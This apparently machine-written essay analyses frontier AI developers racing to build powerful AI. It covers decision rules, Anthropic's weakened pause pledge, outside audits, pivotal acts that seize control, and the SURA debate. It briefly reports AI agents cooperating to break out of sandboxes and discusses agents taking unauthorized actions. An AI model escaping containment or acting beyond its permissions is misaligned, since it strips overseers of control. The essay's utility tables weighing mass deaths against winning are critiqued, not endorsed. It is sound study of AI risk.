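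A developer that judges its current safety correctly may still misjudge how safe it will be at the end of a close race. In several race models, such as the one by Armstrong and colleagues, competitive pressure makes careful developers less careful. The worked example adds the same 5 points to both developers' risk, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. If hurrying adds more than 11 points to the careful developer's risk and still adds 5 to the rival's, racing makes catastrophe more likely. Hurrying may well add that much to the careful developer's risk, because it has more safety work to cut.

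There is some evidence of erosion at real companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparative rating by a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems became too dangerous. Some now make such a pause depend on what competitors do. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic drifted over a longer period, from being unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all, to aiming to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, to seeing a push toward recursive self-improvement as desirable.

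According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends the change to Anthropic's pledge as necessary for flexibility. A company can reasonably think that promising to stop unilaterally would do no good if a more reckless rival took its place. But if the pledge depends on what competitors do, the company's own precautions weaken when rivals turn out to be less careful than expected. The safety advantage that was supposed to justify racing is then smallest in the cases where the developer was counting on it.

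Nobody knows how much of this drift has raised the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic's models and safety methods have changed enormously since it made its early promises, and an old promise may no longer fit. The drift still matters for the estimate of x, because a developer that estimated its own risk at 10% on the assumption that it would stop when it saw danger has to estimate again after giving up that promise.

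### Helping a developer that is only somewhat safer

Investors, customers and employees also have to decide whether to help the developer that seems more careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what happens when an outsider, such as a government or a cloud computing company, gives one developer cheaper computing power. In the model, whether to help the more careful developer depends on how much more careful it is.

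Each developer in the model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of the total performance, so a developer with twice its rival's performance wins two-thirds of the time. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster hurts everyone. The odds of a safe outcome are

s = A × X^α / p^θ,

where X is the computing power spent on safety, p is performance, and A measures how easy safety is to achieve. Alpha (α) sets how quickly spending on safety pays off, and theta (θ) sets how much harder a more capable system is to make safe.

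The formula shows why helping a developer can make its system less safe. Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. If θ is 1, a developer that doubles the computing power for each gets a more capable system that is exactly as safe as before. If θ is 2, its odds of a safe outcome fall by about 29%. Cheaper computing power improves safety only if the developer puts enough of it into safety.

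Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes A is low, meaning safety is expensive. In their main illustration, the true value of A is 10, which one developer knows, while the other wrongly thinks safety is easier. An outsider can halve the price of computing power for one of them. Helping the first developer is better for overall safety when the second's mistake is huge. When the mistake is smaller, helping the second can be better, and helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often reduces safety.

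A similar result appears in a variant of the model where the developers differ in how much they fear a disaster. The less fearful developer reacts strongly to competition, so when its careful rival gets help, it cuts corners to keep up, and the careful one may not be able to make up for the lost safety. If the less fearful developer gets the help instead, it feels less pressure and spends more on safety, while its careful rival is unwilling to sacrifice as much safety to catch up. Very large subsidies have a different effect, because a developer so far ahead that nobody can catch it can be very safe, whichever developer it is.

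The result about beliefs requires that only the winner can cause a disaster, as in the worked example. It fails if every developer's system is dangerous regardless of who wins. Jensen and colleagues also established their claims by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, not by a general proof. The developers in their model all want to win, and value safety mainly because a disaster would spoil the prize. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that cared only about safety would behave differently.

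Even so, the model implies that anyone who wants to back the safer company needs stronger evidence. A supporter who is right that a developer is safer could still do harm if the developer isn't *much* safer. The developer itself faces a further difficulty, because both developers in the illustration act with complete confidence on what they believe about A, and the overconfident one cannot tell from its own perspective that it is the dangerous one.

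### What outside assessments have found

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has recently reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on its own risks from automated research and development (R&D), meaning AI doing the work of improving AI. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the February report that the risk of a catastrophe from this source was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish that. It agreed mainly because of evidence that appeared after the report. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a "no".

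In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that describing the speedup as roughly twofold would have been more informative than describing it as less than twofold. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already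 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The small difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" matters because Anthropic's own policy set a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the published evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while the company was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" it. A few days later, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

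This looks like a self-serving error by the company, but outsiders had expected even less acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speedup, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had predicted a speedup factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. So not every favorable error is self-serving. An independent estimate isn't influenced by the company's motives, but it can still be wrong because the question is hard.

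METR's new estimate is very uncertain. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025. By Brinsa's account, a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the poll as very loose evidence, and it was about the speed of individual work, not the pace of model improvement. Still, it suggests that people inside a laboratory can't simply infer the overall pace from their own experience.

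All of this concerns how fast AI is improving at one company. The argument for racing needs a comparison between companies, and the nearest thing to one is the Future of Life Institute's index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives Anthropic's overall grade as C+ and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as C. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds the scores behind the letters, which are on a scale from 0 to 4:

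| Developer | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | Not given | F |

Anthropic also led in five of the six areas the index covers, and the reviewers found that executives at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sound more reassuring about safety than their companies' behavior justifies. Both findings support Anthropic's claim to be the safer developer. Some of the distrust that Zarkesh criticizes may be deserved.

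But the index measures practices such as transparency and governance, and nobody knows how to convert a lead of 0.38 grade points over OpenAI into percentage points of catastrophe risk. In the worked example, racing makes catastrophe less likely only if the developer is at least 12.5 percentage points safer than its rival. No company scored above C− on existential safety, the area most relevant to the question. On these ratings, Anthropic looks somewhat safer than its nearest competitors and much safer than the companies at the bottom. The case for racing therefore depends on which company would be first if Anthropic were not, and at present that is more likely to be OpenAI than Mistral.

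### How much error each rule can tolerate

The developer in the worked example puts its own risk at 10%, and every rule that gives an answer for those numbers recommends racing. The rules differ in how wrong the developer can be before the answer changes:

| Rule | Break-even own risk | Break-even if the rival's risk is really 20% | Choice if own risk averages 24% and the rival's is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
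| Expected utility (v = 0.8) | 33% | 25% | Race |
| Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² | 23% | 14% | Hold back |
| Capped utility (v = 0.95) | 21% | 12% | Hold back |
| Least chance of catastrophe | 17.5% | 7.5% | Hold back |

Expected utility has the widest margin, since the developer's risk could be more than three times its estimate and racing would still be the better choice. Calling this robustness would be a mistake, because the part of the margin above 17.5% comes from the developer's preference for its own win, not from making catastrophe less likely.

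Overestimating the rival's risk is as harmful as underestimating one's own. If the rival's risk is 20%, all the break-even levels fall by 8 to 10 percentage points, and a developer that wants only to avoid catastrophe should hold back even if its own risk really is 10%.

Now suppose the developer takes the possibility of error seriously. It decides there is a 60% chance that it is as safe as it thinks, with an own risk of 10%, and a 40% chance that it has badly misjudged itself and its own risk is 45%. The average is

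0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 45% = 24%.

The developer can use this average under all four rules, because the chance of each outcome changes linearly with x. Expected utility still favors racing, by 0.615 to 0.580, but the other three rules now favor holding back. Risk weighting does so narrowly, by 0.400 to 0.395, and capped utility by 0.675 to 0.664. The chance of catastrophe is 32% if the developer races and 29.4% if it holds back.

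If the developer had used only its most likely figure, 10%, all four rules would have told it to race. The doubt about itself changes the answer under three of them, although the developer still thinks it is probably right. Under expected utility, the doubt isn't enough. Racing is better by 0.091 if the developer is right about itself and worse by 0.049 if it is wrong, so at 60% confidence the gamble pays. The 40% is as invented as the other numbers, and under expected utility the developer would hold back only if it thought the chance of having misjudged itself was above about 65%. (A developer that can't put a probability on its own misjudgment needs the rules for ranges of probabilities instead.)

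### Checks that would correct the estimate

The most useful check would be to have the same outside evaluators examine several laboratories by the same method. The decision depends mostly on the difference between x and y, so if the evaluators were too pessimistic about every laboratory by 10 points, most of their error would cancel out. Anthropic's own comparison of itself with OpenAI lacks this advantage because its views of the two companies rest on very different evidence.

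An independent estimate would also correct for selection. If the laboratory with the lowest of five honest estimates had somebody else estimate its risk afresh, the new figure would average 30% rather than 18%, because the chance error that lowered the first estimate wouldn't carry over. This works only if the evaluators start from the evidence rather than the laboratory's own conclusion.

Evaluators also need the freedom to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It redacted nothing, and they didn't change their conclusions. In the later study of acceleration, METR had much better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence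 that the evaluators found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check.

That is a fair reason for a company that fears a faster race, but it means the public can't verify the claim that the company is safe enough to be in one. Showing the full evidence to a body that doesn't compete with Anthropic would avoid the problem. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the unredacted report.

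Developers could do some of this testing themselves without much effort. Senior staff at each laboratory could estimate the risk at every laboratory, and an outsider could compare the estimates after discarding everyone's rating of their own employer. If a developer looks safer than its rivals only when its own staff's ratings are included, it should stop relying on that apparent advantage. A laboratory could also record predictions that it can check within months, such as how often its AI agents will take unauthorized actions. If the results are regularly worse than predicted, the gap is a rough measure of the laboratory's optimism.

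Repeating the assessment as the race tightens would help the developer notice when pressure erodes safety, as would deciding in advance what level of risk would make it stop. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. A numerical threshold set early is harder to adjust to fit the latest estimate, though a company can still abandon it, as several have abandoned their pledges to pause.

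A developer in a race may feel that it has no time to check its own safety. Suppose that a perfect test could tell the developer whether its own risk is 10% or 45%, and that it would race in the first case and hold back in the second. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 27.6%, lower than with either racing or holding back untested. Expected utility would rise from 0.615 to 0.635, so even a developer that would race without the test under this rule should take it. The cautious risk-weighted developer, which did better by refusing a free test in an earlier example, should take this one too, since its score rises from 0.400 to 0.435. Under expected utility, the test would be worth taking even if the delay cut the developer's chance of being first from 50% to 41%. A real assessment would be far less reliable, so it would justify only a shorter delay.

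## Deciding which means the goal can justify

A developer that has checked its own safety and still thinks it should win has to decide what it may do to win. The decision rules alone aren't enough to answer this, because every rule would rank sabotage and honest work equally if both led to the same futures with the same probabilities.

### From working faster to seizing power

Working faster is the mildest option. Companies do it all the time, and the main objection here is the added danger from hurrying. Testing less is worse, because the developer knowingly gives up a chance to find out that its AI is dangerous. If cutting tests raised the chance of being first in the worked example from 50% to 60%, a developer maximizing expected utility would accept up to 5.5 extra percentage points of risk from its own AI. One that only wanted to avoid catastrophe would accept up to 3.3 points.

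Weakening a public commitment wrongs the people who relied on it, even if nothing bad happens. Secrecy stops outsiders from objecting to a risk they face, though it also has innocent uses, such as protecting a model from thieves. Sabotage and force harm people directly and invite retaliation. The most extreme option is a pivotal act, which ends the race by giving one party enough power to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI.

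This order is only rough, since skipping a test could kill more people than a minor act of sabotage. But the later options generally give other people less say in the decision, and nobody may be able to reverse a pivotal act.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The best-documented case of a weakened commitment is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

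Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone, since a report by the think tank RAND described the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement relayed by Firstpost.

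*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes two further arguments. The first is that if Anthropic paused while others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the argument for racing, applied to whether to keep a promise. The second is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

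The promise was always weaker than it looked. The 2023 version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and says the company is responsible for that. One reader commented on the post on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them.

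Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the commitment and pause, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its extra risk was small even when it wasn't. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more critical of the new policy but agrees that openly breaking a commitment now is better than silently breaking it later.

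This is a good defense of being open about the change, but a weaker one of the two years before, when people judged the company partly by a promise they took to be firm. If the reader's account is right, the more serious wrong was letting them go on believing the promise was firm.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with other measures. It kept its existing safeguards, promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, and set itself nonbinding public safety goals. It also promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable. Williams and Freund came to view the update more favorably for these reasons, but they note that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In the worked example, if the developer's weaker promises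 made its rival 6 percentage points more dangerous, racing would no longer reduce the chance of catastrophe.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it considered a pause appropriate. It has since used some of that freedom. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But the public can no longer know in advance what would make the company stop.

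### How many deaths winning could outweigh

Suppose the developer in the worked example is already racing, and some extreme act would raise its chance of being first from 0.5 to 0.9. A win by the developer is worth 0.85 on average, after the danger from hurrying. A win by the rival is worth 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52. The act therefore adds

0.4 × (0.85 − 0.52) = 0.132

to expected utility. If the developer scores a good future as 8 billion lives, roughly the number of people alive today, 0.132 is worth about 1.06 billion lives. Under expected utility, the developer should go ahead even if the act was certain to kill a billion people.

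The result depends on the developer's risk and on how it values the rival's safe win:

| Own risk | Value of a rival's safe win (v) | Gain from the act | Deaths the gain could outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.132 | 1.06 billion |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.093 | 740 million |
| 10% | 1 | 0.080 | 640 million |
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.052 | 420 million |
| 30% | 1 | 0 | None |

In the last row the developer is exactly as dangerous as its rival and doesn't mind which of them wins, so it has no reason to do anything extreme. In the fourth row it is no safer than its rival, but the rule would let it kill 420 million people because it prefers its own future.

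Unbounded utility makes the problem worse, since a developer can raise the acceptable number of deaths by imagining a better future. But even with v at 0.95, which could result from a cap on utility, the table shows the act outweighing hundreds of millions of deaths.

### When caution recommends the extreme act

Risk weighting gives the act even more value. With r(p) = p², increasing the chance of being first from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score for racing from 0.486 to 0.668. That gain of 0.182 is equivalent to about 1.5 billion lives. The act raises the chance that somebody wins safely from 75% to 83%, and caution makes a developer care more about that improvement.

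Maximin produced a tie in the original example, but it can favor extreme acts when some outcome is scored worse than extinction. Suppose the rival might set up a permanent tyranny, which the developer scores at −1, while extinction scores 0. Any option that leaves the rival a chance of winning has a worst outcome of −1. An act that guaranteed the rival could never win would have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin would favor it whether it carried a 1% or a 99% chance of extinction. For the same reason, maximin would favor deliberately causing extinction over leaving the rival any chance of winning.

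This argument depends entirely on the developer ranking tyranny as worse than extinction, and people disagree about that. In comments on a forum link post, *When AI Builds Itself*, one person argues that AI that obeyed its makers would mean permanent subjugation for most of the world, which is "as bad as death or worse". Another replies that this would be true only under particularly sadistic rulers, and not under about 99% of the people who might end up in charge. Many people have lived under dictatorships without concluding that they would be better off dead, which is some evidence for the second view. A developer that takes the first view must at least ask the people it proposes to save in this way whether they agree.

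### The pivotal act

A successful pivotal act would both raise the developer's chance of winning and remove the need to hurry. In the worked example, the future would then be worth 0.90 on average, compared with 0.685 from racing. But the attempt itself might cause a catastrophe, for instance by starting a war. A developer maximizing expected utility would make the attempt if the chance of that were below about 24%. Even a developer that only wanted to minimize the chance of catastrophe would accept a chance of up to about 17%.

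Some people think Anthropic is heading for such an attempt. CA23 (2026) infers from the company's behavior in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause to spend its lead on safety research. CA23 expects that Anthropic would then complete an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gamble on a pivotal act.

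CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed but presents a case for it. It is one of the few complete plans for making humanity permanently safe, and it might be the best one if the risk of AI turning against its makers is negligible. Present-day humans are also not especially moral, which could motivate a careful company to accumulate power. But the pause in the middle is supposed to make the plan safe, and CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month. With so little time, the developer would be gambling with an AI nearly as dangerous as the one it had hurried to build.

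This is a critic's reading, and Anthropic has stated a different position. Claude's Constitution, by Askell and colleagues, counts a global takeover by a group of people among the most catastrophic outcomes, and includes Anthropic and its employees among those who might attempt it. But the passage concerns people who seize power "illegitimately and non-collaboratively", and someone who has decided to save the world may sincerely think that their own takeover is legitimate.

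Even a winner with good intentions would have to decide what to do with its lead. In *Winning Arms Races*, the blogger Gwern imagines a country that has AGI a year before its rival. It could use force against the rival's AI programs, share the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. Gwern asks what the point of winning was if the leader has no idea which it would choose. If it secretly intends to use force, someone should say who would make that decision and why anyone expects them to follow the plan. These questions are a problem for the argument for racing, which concludes only that "we should be first", because the most dangerous choices might come after that.

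A coalition of governments would have a better claim to act than a company. Amodei has supported an "entente" in which democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that if the United States and China race to AGI, only the machines will win. If he is right, the risk is high and about the same whether the developer or its rival wins, so winning adds little, however legitimate the winner is.

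### Consent

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. He is unsure, but he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything they can to change the circumstances.

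People may have a right not to be put at serious risk without their consent. In the worked example, a developer that races has a 7.5% chance of causing a catastrophe with its own AI. If that catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the expected death toll is 600 million. A rival's willingness to impose a similar risk doesn't mean the people who would die have consented to it.

Defenders of racing reply that this differs from an ordinary killing. The victim of a murder would otherwise have lived, but if the developer holds back, a rival's AI may kill the same people. This difference weakens the complaint of anyone the rival's AI would have killed. But if the two developers' AIs fail independently, there is about a 7% chance that racing causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, and in such a catastrophe everyone has the full complaint.

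But a strict right not to be put at risk without consent would forbid too much. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and even a developer that holds back has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. We tolerate traffic because the risk to each person is small, nearly everyone benefits from the roads, and elected governments set the rules. Billions of people can't each consent to the risks of AI, so the closest substitute is probably a decision by public authorities that answer to them. A company that races on its own estimate, without such a decision, has neither consent nor the closest substitute for it.

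Sabotage and force are easier to judge because the developer deliberately harms identifiable people who have not consented, rather than exposing them to a risk.

### Rules that everyone might follow

Another way to judge an act is to ask what would happen if everyone in a similar position did the same. Suppose every developer sabotages its rival if it believes it is safer. Two developers that each believe they are the safer one will sabotage each other. Their chances of being first will return roughly to where they started, so the gain of 0.132 will disappear, but the damage and resentment will remain.

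A critic can object that a rule is worth following only if others follow it too. If one laboratory stopped building AI, its competitors would probably carry on, so the benefits of everyone stopping give it no reason to stop alone. This is a strong objection to a rule against working fast, which hardly any company follows. It is much weaker against rules that forbid sabotage and deception, because most companies largely obey them. A developer that breaks one of these rules makes it easier for others to break it, including companies the developer considers dangerous.

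### Arguments for taking power

Self-serving error is worst when people conclude that they should take power. They are judging an argument for their own power, and if they succeed, nobody may be able to correct them. Suppose only one in ten groups that reach this conclusion is right. Permitting all such groups to act on it would then do good on balance only if the average group that was right did more than nine times as much good as the average group that was wrong did harm.

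Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to aggressively pursue its business interests, and even to challenge the US government. He is describing commercial and political behavior, not a plan to seize power, and a company can have good reasons to oppose a government. But the same belief could excuse more extreme behavior, and it would feel just as sincere to the people who held it.

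But if a group really is the one in ten, its distrust of itself may let somebody worse win. A sensible compromise is to demand more evidence for acts that can't be undone, and to exclude the group's own confidence from that evidence.

### When enough is at stake

Many people who accept moral constraints also think that high enough stakes can override them. They say it is wrong to kill an innocent person, but perhaps not if that is the only way to save a million others. Since the race might decide whether humanity survives, a developer could argue that the stakes are already high enough to override its own constraints.

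Suppose a constraint against killing stops applying once an act is worth a billion lives. On the developer's estimates, the extreme act is worth 1.06 billion, so it is permitted. But if the developer's own risk is 12% instead of 10%, the act is worth 992 million and remains forbidden. Nobody can estimate the danger from AI to within 2 percentage points. A threshold of 500 million would allow for larger errors, since the developer's own risk could be as high as 27% before the act became forbidden, but it would also permit the act for a smaller benefit. With either threshold, the constraint depends on the self-serving estimate it was supposed to guard against.

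The race also differs from the cases that make yielding attractive, in which killing reliably prevents an otherwise certain disaster. In the race, the act reduces the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 17%, so in most cases it would kill people without affecting whether humanity survived.

A better exception would require that independent experts had confirmed the danger, that milder measures had failed, that the act would very probably work, and that someone accountable to the public had authorized it. If all four conditions were met, a government could usually act instead of the developer. There could still be an emergency in which no government would act in time, and a constraint with no exceptions might then lead to disaster. But a developer's belief that it is in such an emergency is weak evidence that it is.

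In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls it "easy to say" that no action is too extreme. He argues that even government measures against AI risk should impose the least burden necessary, partly because they may coerce people who doubt the risk and could turn out to be right. This applies even more strongly to a company, which has no public mandate to coerce anyone.

### Saunders's principles for the race

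In *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), William Saunders, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, proposes rules for people who might be wrong about whether racing is justified. He defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for others, on the grounds that the world is better off if you win. This definition covers every means discussed here, not only speed.

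His eight principles, in brief, are:

1. Seek the broadest legitimate authority you can for risky decisions.
2. Don't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
3. Decide in advance when you would stop racing, and how.
4. Keep accurate information about how close the race is.
5. Weigh how bad a rival's win would be against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously try the alternatives.
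7. Don't give power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when you can no longer uphold your own principles.

The second principle is the most demanding. Saunders thinks benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms are not enough, because the calculation could easily be wrong, and suggests that ten times might be. In the worked example, if the two AIs fail independently, racing does about two and a half times as much expected good as harm, so it falls short of that margin. Even if the developer's own risk were zero, the ratio would be only about 4.6, because hurrying makes the rival more dangerous too. A tenfold margin would therefore stop some developers whose racing would make the world safer. That may be acceptable, given how easily developers overestimate their own safety, but the loss is large if less careful rivals ignore the principle.

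Saunders also wants independent reviewers to examine the case for taking a risk, treating costs and benefits with equal rigor. He ranks kinds of evidence from mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI, down to "vibes". Evidence ranks near the bottom when a system has behaved dangerously and its developers have patched that one behavior without understanding it. He considers such evidence unacceptable when the risk is catastrophic, since nobody knows how many similar problems remain.

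He takes the Manhattan Project, whose leaders told Congress little about it, as a warning about secrecy. He accepts that some secrets are necessary, but thinks anyone who invokes the enemy should be able to describe a specific threat based on actual intelligence. He wouldn't condone sabotage today, or by anyone but a government. Even then, he would consider it only against a party that was behaving recklessly, as a possible alternative to a more dangerous race. This rules out sabotage by a company, however dangerous it believes its competitor to be.

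The principles about stopping are easier to follow. Saunders suggests that a laboratory could stay open but switch from making its models more capable to making them reliable, once its lead was large enough or its rival had become less worrying. He points out that some people joined the Manhattan Project to beat Hitler to the bomb, and that their reason disappeared when it became clear that Germany would not build one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned at that point, but the project continued.

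Saunders says he began to form his principles when OpenAI was drafting a policy on dangerous capabilities. The first draft didn't say whether the company would release a system in its highest risk category, and a senior executive asked staff, in effect, whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI agreed not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and Saunders eventually lost trust in the leadership.

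He thinks the safest default for someone who can't uphold these principles from inside a company is to leave. If many of the most careful people follow that advice, the company may become less safe, so an employee can argue for staying in the same way that a developer argues for racing. But an employee who stays for that reason needs the same exit plan as a developer that races. Otherwise, the argument will justify staying whatever the company does.

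## Applying the rules to the 2026 dispute over stopping unilaterally

In the fall of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander posted "Against SURA", an essay that set off a long public argument about whether careful AI developers should stop. The essay rejects a view he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, which says that a company that takes the danger seriously must stop regardless of what its rivals do, that its employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that a country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others keep racing. Alexander complains that SURA includes no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

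His first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He doubts it will happen, so he also wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) summarizes Plan C in four steps. "Alignment-pilled" companies, those that take seriously the problem of getting AI to share human values, first widen their lead over the rest. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves. They then put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible, and release it "at the last possible moment" before the other companies catch up.

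Plan C is racing with a planned slowdown near the end. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander expects a large share of humanity's chances to come from Plan C, and thinks that persuading the careful companies to stop now would wreck it. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees. He argues that companies can afford costly precautions only if they have a lead and some market power, and that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and take more risks. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of the sponsorship.)

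### Irving's pause

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause that a company could begin alone. The company would announce that it had stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It would move the staff to safety research and products instead of firing them. If the pause didn't lead others to pause, the company would resume training.

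The company would also define the pause for itself. Irving considers this much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, because the company can describe the pause in terms of its existing teams and projects. It would invite other companies and countries to help strengthen the definition later.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes something similar for a country. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

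Neither proposal fits Alexander's description of SURA, since both cover what happens if the race continues. But they give up some of the lead that Plan C is supposed to save.

### Disagreements about probabilities

According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only if some combination of four assumptions is true: making AI safe is close to hopeless under Plan C, racing uses up valuable time, people who quit help to bring about a pause, and racing to superintelligence is evil in itself. The last is a moral claim, but the others are mostly predictions. Mowshowitz replies that SURA could be right even if all four were false, because there may be other reasons to stop.

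How well Plan C would work depends on how much a lead would let the developer reduce its risk. Suppose that whenever the developer in the worked example wins the race, its lead is long enough to cut its own risk from 15% to 5% before release. Racing would then have an expected utility of 0.735 instead of 0.685, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 20%.

CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If he is right, Plan C can't add much safety, even with a lead at the top of Amodei's range. If one extra year of work would be enough, as more optimistic people hope, a few months might help a lot.

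Plan C also requires the careful companies to recognize the right moment to stop. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three things that help people develop AI safely: progress in making it safe, the ability to judge how risky it is, and the ability to hold back when necessary. Plan C needs all three at once, at the end of a race. A company that misjudges the danger by a few months might start its safety work too late, or use up its lead too early. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.)

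Decker offers a different reason not to stop now. He sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. If he is right, a pause today is less urgent, but today's lead is also less valuable, because a company that is two months ahead now would have to stay ahead for three years before it could use the lead on the systems Decker thinks might be dangerous.

Mowshowitz considers it obvious that people who quit the major laboratories and raise the alarm have an effect. Siddiqui (2026) provides some support, reporting in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's new caution in September followed resignations and viral warnings from former researchers. But the caution also followed disclosures about AI agents working together to break out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, so nobody can tell how much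 the resignations contributed.

Mowshowitz concedes more about Plan C than his title suggests. He accepts that Plan A may fail and that the world as a whole should prepare for that, but he denies that every person or group therefore has to work on both plans. He thinks extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, while more reasonable forms would probably help it, though he isn't sure.

### How likely others must be to follow

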